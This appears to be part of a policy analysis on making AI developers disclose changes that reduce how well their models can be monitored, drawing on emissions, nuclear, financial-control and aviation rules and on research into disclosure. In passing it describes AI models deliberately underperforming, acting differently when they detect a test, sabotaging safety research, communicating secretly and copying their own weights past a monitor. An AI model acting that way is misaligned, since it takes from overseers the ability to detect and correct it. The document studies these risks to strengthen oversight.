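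The comparison deliberately allows for ordinary progress. If better pretraining added 10 points overall and 8 without written reasoning, the excess would be zero, even though the model could now do more without reasoning that anyone could read. Neither the excess nor the depth would show that change, so companies should publish the no-CoT score alongside the excess. Redwood Research would ideally focus the score on the most dangerous abilities, such as undermining oversight or communicating secretly with other agents.

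These tests are harder to standardise than depth. A model told to answer immediately may perform below its ability, possibly on purpose. Redwood Research wants developers to train the model on similar tasks first to bring out what it can do, but Sheffield and colleagues warn that heavy training could teach it new abilities. The results also depend on the questions. Subramani selected problems that require several steps of reasoning and found that, without a chain of thought, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on all of them, while Astra's results ranged from good to bad. A company that chose its own questions could make the increase look large or small, so an evaluator should choose them before seeing the results.

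A company also can't measure no-CoT capability while it is choosing an architecture, because it hasn't trained the model yet. It can calculate depth the same way as for a finished model, but it has to project the no-CoT score from small trial models. It could publish that projection with the depth, then replace it with the measured score after training. Outsiders could compare the two scores to judge how far to trust the company's next projection.

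## How other industries disclose changes that weaken oversight, and whether it works

An AI developer may be tempted to make a model cheaper to run even if that makes it harder to monitor. Carmakers, nuclear operators, listed companies and aircraft manufacturers can also save money by weakening a safeguard or a check on their own conduct. US law requires each of them to report at least some such changes. The rules differ in how large a change has to be before it must be reported, who learns of it, and whether the firm may go ahead before anyone has had a chance to object.

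### Vehicle emissions

A car's pollution controls don't always run at full strength. The engine's software may turn them down during a cold start, for example, or when a part is about to overheat. The US regulation *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* (eCFR) defines an "auxiliary emission control device" as any element of a car's design, including software, that senses a condition such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response.

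A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. Its application must list every device that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions it senses, and must name those conditions. If a device makes the controls less effective, the carmaker must also justify it in detail and explain why it isn't an illegal "defeat device". A device that weakens the controls in normal driving is a defeat device unless an exception applies. There are exceptions, for example, for conditions the official tests already cover and for preventing damage to the car or an accident, but not for saving money.

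Carmakers must justify a device however small its effect. They must also notify the EPA of changes they make during production, with the reason for each and its effect on emissions. An older application rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) allows the EPA to reject a justification in light of the available technology, and to reject the whole application with it. The EPA can also demand further information within 15 business days, according to the text reproduced by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides. The same text refers to separate provisions on confidential information, so a carmaker can explain a device to the EPA without explaining it to rivals.

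An AI version of this rule would require a developer to list its length penalty and its looped layers, justify each before release, and give the details only to a regulator. That would satisfy most people who object to publishing designs.

Volkswagen evaded the rule by leaving the most important device off its list. Software in its diesel cars used signals such as speed and steering wheel position to recognise the official laboratory test, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The EPA found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information requirements* (2011) contains the same duty to list and justify devices, so the duty applied while Volkswagen was selling these cars.

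Road tests led the EPA to the software, which it had not found by reading Volkswagen's applications. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable equipment, drove them on ordinary roads and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of about $1.5 billion. The law at the time allowed civil penalties of up to $37,500 per car.

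The duty to disclose didn't prevent Volkswagen's emissions fraud, but it made the fraud easier to punish. The EPA could accuse the company both of installing the software and of failing to disclose it, and Volkswagen couldn't claim that the EPA hadn't asked for this information.

The current rules also require carmakers to test cars that customers have been driving. For a group of more than 250,000 similar vehicles, the maker must test four with at least 10,000 miles and six with at least 50,000. But the main exhaust tests follow standard laboratory driving cycles, so a car with software that recognises those cycles could still pass. AI developers that report monitorability have a similar problem, because a model could behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Unlike Volkswagen, where at least some of the engineers knew about the deception, an AI developer could be misled by its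 own model while trying to report honestly.

### Nuclear emergency plans

Every US nuclear plant has a plan for responding to a release of radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves the plan, and under a rule known as 50.54(q) the operator needs the NRC's permission to make the plan less effective. *Changes to 10 CFR 50.54(q) for Emergency Plans*, a presentation by NRC project manager Adams, sets out the rule's text and explains how it works.

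A "reduction in effectiveness" is any change to a nuclear operator's emergency plan that makes the operator less able to perform an emergency planning function. Possible examples are having fewer staff on a shift, taking longer to bring in extra people, or deleting one of the conditions for declaring an emergency. Before making such a change, the operator must apply to amend its licence and get approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In the application, it must identify the change, give the reason for it, and explain why the revised plan would still meet the NRC's requirements.

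A revised plan that meets the general requirements can still need approval. Adams explains that the requirements are broad, and that an operator may have had to promise more because of a weakness specific to its site. For example, if the general standard for bringing in extra staff were 60 minutes and a plant had promised 30, moving to 45 would meet the standard but make the plan less effective.

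The NRC introduced this process so that operators could make minor changes, such as updating telephone numbers and job titles, without asking first. Before making a change, they must do an analysis showing that it does not reduce effectiveness. They must send the NRC a report with a summary of the analysis within 30 days of making the change, and keep a record of the change for three years.

That requirement addresses the incentive not to test, because an operator can't make the change without doing the analysis. Under the same rule, an AI developer would need evidence that a length penalty caused no harm before adding it, and couldn't add it untested and then truthfully report that it knew of no harm.

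The approval requirement covers only deliberate changes to the plan. If a volunteer fire department that the plant relies on disbands, or somebody calibrates a radiation monitor wrongly, the operator doesn't need approval, but it still has to deal with the problem because it has a separate duty to keep the plan effective. Losing monitorability through better pretraining, or by accidentally showing a grader the chain of thought, is more like losing the fire department than deciding to cut staff, so a rule that covered only deliberate choices would miss it.

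The NRC can fine an operator more than $300,000 per violation per day, and can suspend or revoke its licence. It is also revising many of its reactor rules. In July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting reactors of every type choose a more flexible, performance-based approach to emergency planning, with conforming edits to 50.54(q). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which collects dates from the NRC's website, listed February 26, 2027, as the final rule's expected date. The NRC's separate rules for advanced reactors, which became final in March 2026, still define a reduction in effectiveness and provide for prior approval of some changes (eCFR).

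Prior approval is easier to run for nuclear plants than it would be for AI. The United States has about a hundred power reactors, and their emergency plans change slowly. A frontier developer may change its training rewards many times in a month, and a regulator that had to approve each change would soon fall behind. Prior approval would work better for architecture, because a developer chooses it only once per model.

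### Internal financial controls

Internal controls are the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring a second person to approve every large payment. Like an AI monitor, they exist to catch mistakes and misconduct by whoever does the work. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires the managers of listed companies to assess these controls every year.

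Item 308 of Regulation S-K, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, sets out what public companies must report about their internal control over financial reporting. Under the text reproduced in LegalFix's *Internal control over financial reporting*, the annual report must state that management is responsible for the controls, name the framework management used to evaluate them, and give management's assessment of whether they work. The text in FindLaw's *Internal control over financial reporting* also requires the company to keep evidence that reasonably supports the assessment. Many companies, though not the smallest or newest, also need an outside auditor's opinion on the controls.

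Deloitte's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* notes that companies must disclose material changes to their financial reporting controls every quarter. A parallel rule for small businesses in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008) gives the usual wording, which covers any change that "has materially affected, or is reasonably likely to materially affect" the controls. A company therefore has to report a change that will probably weaken its controls, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

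A more serious problem is a "material weakness", a term the SEC added to its rules in *Amendments to Rules Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*. A company has one if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls will fail to prevent or catch a material error in its accounts in time. BDO's *Management Mini Guide for Evaluating Control Deficiencies* quotes the SEC's guidance that managers who find even one material weakness may not describe their controls as effective.

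This would be a useful rule for system cards. Suppose a developer's monitor catches 95% of attempts to steal data but only 40% of attempts to sabotage safety research. The developer could report only an average, or call its monitoring effective and put the 40% in an appendix. Under the SEC's approach, it would have to call its monitoring ineffective if the weakness on sabotage were material.

Public companies publish their financial reports for investors to read. A company can disclose that it has too few qualified accountants without publishing its accounting software, and AI developers could describe a weakness in monitoring at a similar level of detail. An executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

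Companies also can't report a weakness indefinitely instead of fixing it. In 2019, the SEC charged four companies that had disclosed material weaknesses for seven to ten years without fixing them. The fines were small, from $35,000 to $200,000, but the SEC made clear that disclosure does not replace the duty to have working controls. AI developers have no comparable duty to keep their models monitorable, so under most proposals for AI, a developer could disclose the same decline in every system card and still comply fully.

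### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and described that version to its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 2016 Boeing then expanded MCAS to work at low speeds too, where it could move part of the tail about four times as far as before.

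According to Boeing's January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, two of the company's technical pilots learned of the expansion and concealed it from the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The group then left MCAS out of its report, and US airlines' manuals and training materials didn't mention it. MCAS acted on faulty sensor readings on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Most of the money was compensation for airlines.

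According to the same agreement, other Boeing employees had told the FAA staff who judged the aircraft's airworthiness about the expansion, but the agency's training specialists did not know about it. AI companies already file different documents with different offices, so the EU's AI Office might learn about a new architecture from a Model Report while the people assessing a cyberattack by the same model know nothing about it.

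Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The manufacturer of a large airliner must now give the FAA the design details, intended functions and failure modes of any system that changes the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It must also disclose any design change or newly discovered information that would materially alter what it has already submitted. The FAA must set several points during certification to check whether a system has changed enough to count as new. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of Boeing's size.

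The duty to correct earlier submissions would suit AI well, because a developer's first description of a model may be accurate when written but go out of date as training continues for months. This happened to Anthropic's first statement about accidental grading in Opus 4.6, although Anthropic hid nothing and published a correction.

### Restaurant grades

None of these cases shows how firms would have behaved without the rule. Economists have tried to measure that in other industries, most famously restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors already scored restaurants, but customers rarely saw the scores. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose after the cards were introduced and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. By comparing the county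 with the rest of California, they estimated that hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses fell by about 20%. They also found that customers moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the fall.

Policymakers cited the result for years as evidence that disclosure works. Then Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the analysis in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and adding records of illnesses that doctors must report. The effect on illness disappeared. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the cards were introduced, so cases were bound to fall afterwards. The researchers found the same apparent benefit when they applied the method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading.

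The reanalysis is convincing on illness, the outcome that matters most. Jin and Leslie's other findings may still hold, but higher inspection scores are weaker evidence of better hygiene than they seem. Inspectors knew that a restaurant could now lose its A over a few points, and some may have become more lenient. Published monitorability scores could also improve without monitors catching more real misbehaviour, and AI has no equivalent of hospital records to show whether that had happened.

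Reputation alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009) found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean, but that franchised branches tended to rely on the chain's reputation without doing their share to maintain it. Grade cards still improved hygiene significantly. This study has the same limitation, because it measured hygiene rather than illness.

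In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began letting restaurants choose whether to take part in its grading scheme. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, found that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less, but the best A-grade restaurants were also less likely to disclose than weaker A-grade ones. The researchers think the best restaurants stayed silent to show that they didn't need the grade. Customers therefore couldn't safely treat silence as a bad sign. Readers of system cards have the same difficulty. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 didn't mention whether the company had trained on the chain of thought, and the reason turned out to be innocent.

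Leslie thought report cards for health insurers might not work as well as restaurant grades, because customers want different things from insurers, and insurers might chase the grade even if it measured the wrong things (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Restaurant grades are also unusually easy to act on, since a diner can read one in a second and walk next door. A company that has built its software around one AI model can't switch so easily, and very few buyers know what a monitor's detection rate means.

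### What companies report about their own controls

Internal controls are a closer match for monitoring, and the evidence on them is mixed. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues found in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (2009) that investors demanded higher returns from companies with weak controls. When auditors confirmed that a company's controls had improved or worsened, its cost of equity changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. For a company with $10 billion of equity, that is $50 million to $150 million a year, a strong incentive to fix the problem. But Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan (2007) found that the difference in cost of equity largely disappeared after they accounted for other differences between companies with weak controls and other companies.

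The bigger problem is that companies often don't report weak controls. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to such weaknesses. Only 32.4% had acknowledged the weakness while the accounts were wrong, and the proportion fell over time. This is a poor record for one of the most demanding disclosure rules in American business, under which these companies had a legal duty to look for weaknesses and many had auditors checking them. The sample includes only companies whose errors came to light, so it can't establish how often companies in general fail to report.

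*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), by the same researchers and Wu, found no evidence that companies that had stayed silent about their weaknesses were more likely to face lawsuits or SEC action, or to lose their managers or auditors. All of these were more likely at the companies that had reported their weaknesses. One explanation is that a manager who has publicly acknowledged a weakness can't later claim not to have known about it. This is evidence for the worry that a disclosure rule punishes candour, and it suggests that an AI rule needs penalties for silence that are clearly worse than the consequences of reporting.

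### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change the disclosing firm's behavior, sometimes for the worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each had an adviser who could examine the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

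Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those paid more when the other person guessed high suggested about $20 when the conflict of interest was undisclosed, and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The people guessing discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses were less accurate than without disclosure, and the advisers earned more. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated partly because they expected a discount, and partly because they felt that a warning made it fairer to mislead.

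A developer that announces weaker monitoring might similarly feel freer to weaken it again. Readers might also discount its other safety claims too little, because they don't know how much to discount them. An exact figure helps with this second problem. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor flagged 30 cases of serious misbehaviour. If the monitor catches 90% of cases, there were probably about 33, and if it catches 75%, probably about 40. Readers can't estimate the total if they know only that the monitor has become "somewhat less effective".

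The experiment was a single encounter between strangers, and the advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested advisers who could. When they had to disclose any conflict, more of them turned down the arrangement that created it, so that they would have nothing to disclose. This suggests that disclosure should do the most good where a developer has a realistic alternative. A developer can usually do without a length penalty or extra loops, but not easily without better pretraining, so a duty to disclose better pretraining would probably change little.

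### One change under four rules

Suppose a developer trains its model to write shorter reasoning, which makes the model cheaper to run. On the developer's usual test, its monitor caught 90 of every 100 sabotage attempts before the change and now catches 75, with the same rate of false alarms. Misses have risen from 10 to 25 per 100 attempts. The table shows how each rule would apply if Congress had rewritten it for AI monitoring.

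| Rule | Does the fall trigger it? | What the developer would have to do | When | Who would be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emissions | Yes, whatever its size, if it happens in normal use | List the change, justify it, and show that it isn't a banned one | Before release | Regulator, in confidence |
| Nuclear emergency plans | Yes, even if 75% meets the minimum standard | Apply for permission, with the reason and evidence that monitoring is still adequate | Before making the change | Regulator, with public notice |
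| Internal financial controls | Yes, as a material change; possibly also as a material weakness | Describe the change; if it is a material weakness, call the monitoring ineffective | In the next quarterly or annual report | The public |
| Aircraft certification | Yes, if the developer had told the regulator about the 90% | Correct the earlier submission and describe how the monitor now fails | As soon as the regulator requires | Regulator |

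The developer would find the emissions rule the hardest to satisfy, because its only reason for the change is cost and none of the existing exceptions is close to covering that. Read strictly, however, the rule might not apply. It covers controls that adjust to conditions, such as a model that writes less when the servers are busy. If the reasoning were equally short at all times, the regulator would instead check whether the model met a fixed numerical limit, as the EPA does with cars. The outcome would then depend on whether the law had set the minimum detection rate at 70% or 80%.

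Under the nuclear rule, the developer would need an answer before it trained the model to write less. Of the four rules, only this one would reliably give somebody the chance to prevent the change. Under the securities rule, the most people would learn of the change, but possibly months later, after customers had built the cheaper model into their products.

Whether the change also creates a material weakness depends on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose it performs 100 million tasks in a quarter and attempts serious sabotage in one of every 10 million. Of those 10 attempts, the monitor used to miss one on average and now misses 2.5. If other safeguards stop 80% of what the monitor misses, the expected number of successful attempts rises from 0.2 to 0.5 a quarter. The chance of at least one rises from about 18% to 39%, which most people would call a reasonable possibility.

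If the model attempts sabotage only once in every 10 billion tasks, the same change raises the chance from about 0.02% to 0.05%. The detection rates are the same as before, but the weakness is no longer obviously material. A developer that sincerely believes its model is well aligned could use this second calculation to justify not disclosing the change. Nobody can yet measure such rare behaviour well enough to prove the developer wrong, and a less effective monitor makes it harder to measure.

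### No agreed test, baseline or threshold

Each of the four rules relies on something that AI lacks. Carmakers all use the same test cycles, for example, so 0.1 grams per mile means the same thing for a Ford as for a Toyota. AI developers mostly choose their own monitors and tasks. The developer in the example could switch to a stronger monitor that catches 88% on the new model, and report a fall of two points. That would fairly describe how safe its current system is, but it would hide that the model had become much harder to monitor, since the stronger monitor might have caught 97% on the old model.

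Chance can also affect the result. With 100 sabotage attempts on each model, a fall from 90% to 75% is nearly three times the standard error, so it is very probably real. With 40 attempts on each, the same fall is less than twice the standard error, so a developer could plausibly call it noise. A rule that doesn't specify the number of attempts would give developers a reason to run fewer of them.

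The nuclear rule's baseline is the plan that the NRC approved. No regulator has approved any model's monitorability, so an AI rule would need a different baseline. Comparing each model with the previous one, the obvious choice, would let standards slip gradually. If developers had to report only falls of more than five percentage points, a company's score could go from 90% to 86%, 82%, 78% and then 75% over four models without the company reporting anything. The NRC's baseline can also change over time, but each reduction needs the NRC's approval. A disclosure rule could avoid the problem by comparing every new model with the most monitorable one the company had released in, say, the past three years, though this would unfairly penalise a company that had once done unusually well.

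Materiality is the hardest of the three to settle. Accountants have used a rough rule that an error of less than 5% of a company's profit is probably immaterial, but the SEC's staff warned them in 1999 not to rely on it alone. A small error can still be material if it makes a loss look like a profit or conceals a crime. That judgement is difficult, but investors at least agree that they care about the value of their shares.

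For monitoring, it isn't clear what the 5% should be a percentage of. A fall in the detection rate from 90% to 75% is 15 points, and a fall from 99% to 97.5% is only 1.5 points, but both multiply the number of missed cases by 2.5. A threshold in points would miss the second fall, although for a company that relies heavily on its monitor, each fall makes a successful attack 2.5 times as likely. A threshold based on missed cases would catch both, but it would also catch a fall from 99.9% to 99.7%, which few tests are large enough to detect. The average can also mislead, as the SEC's staff warned about profits. A two-point fall that came entirely from the model no longer mentioning that it was copying its own weights to another computer would matter more than a fifteen-point fall spread over minor cheating on programming tests.
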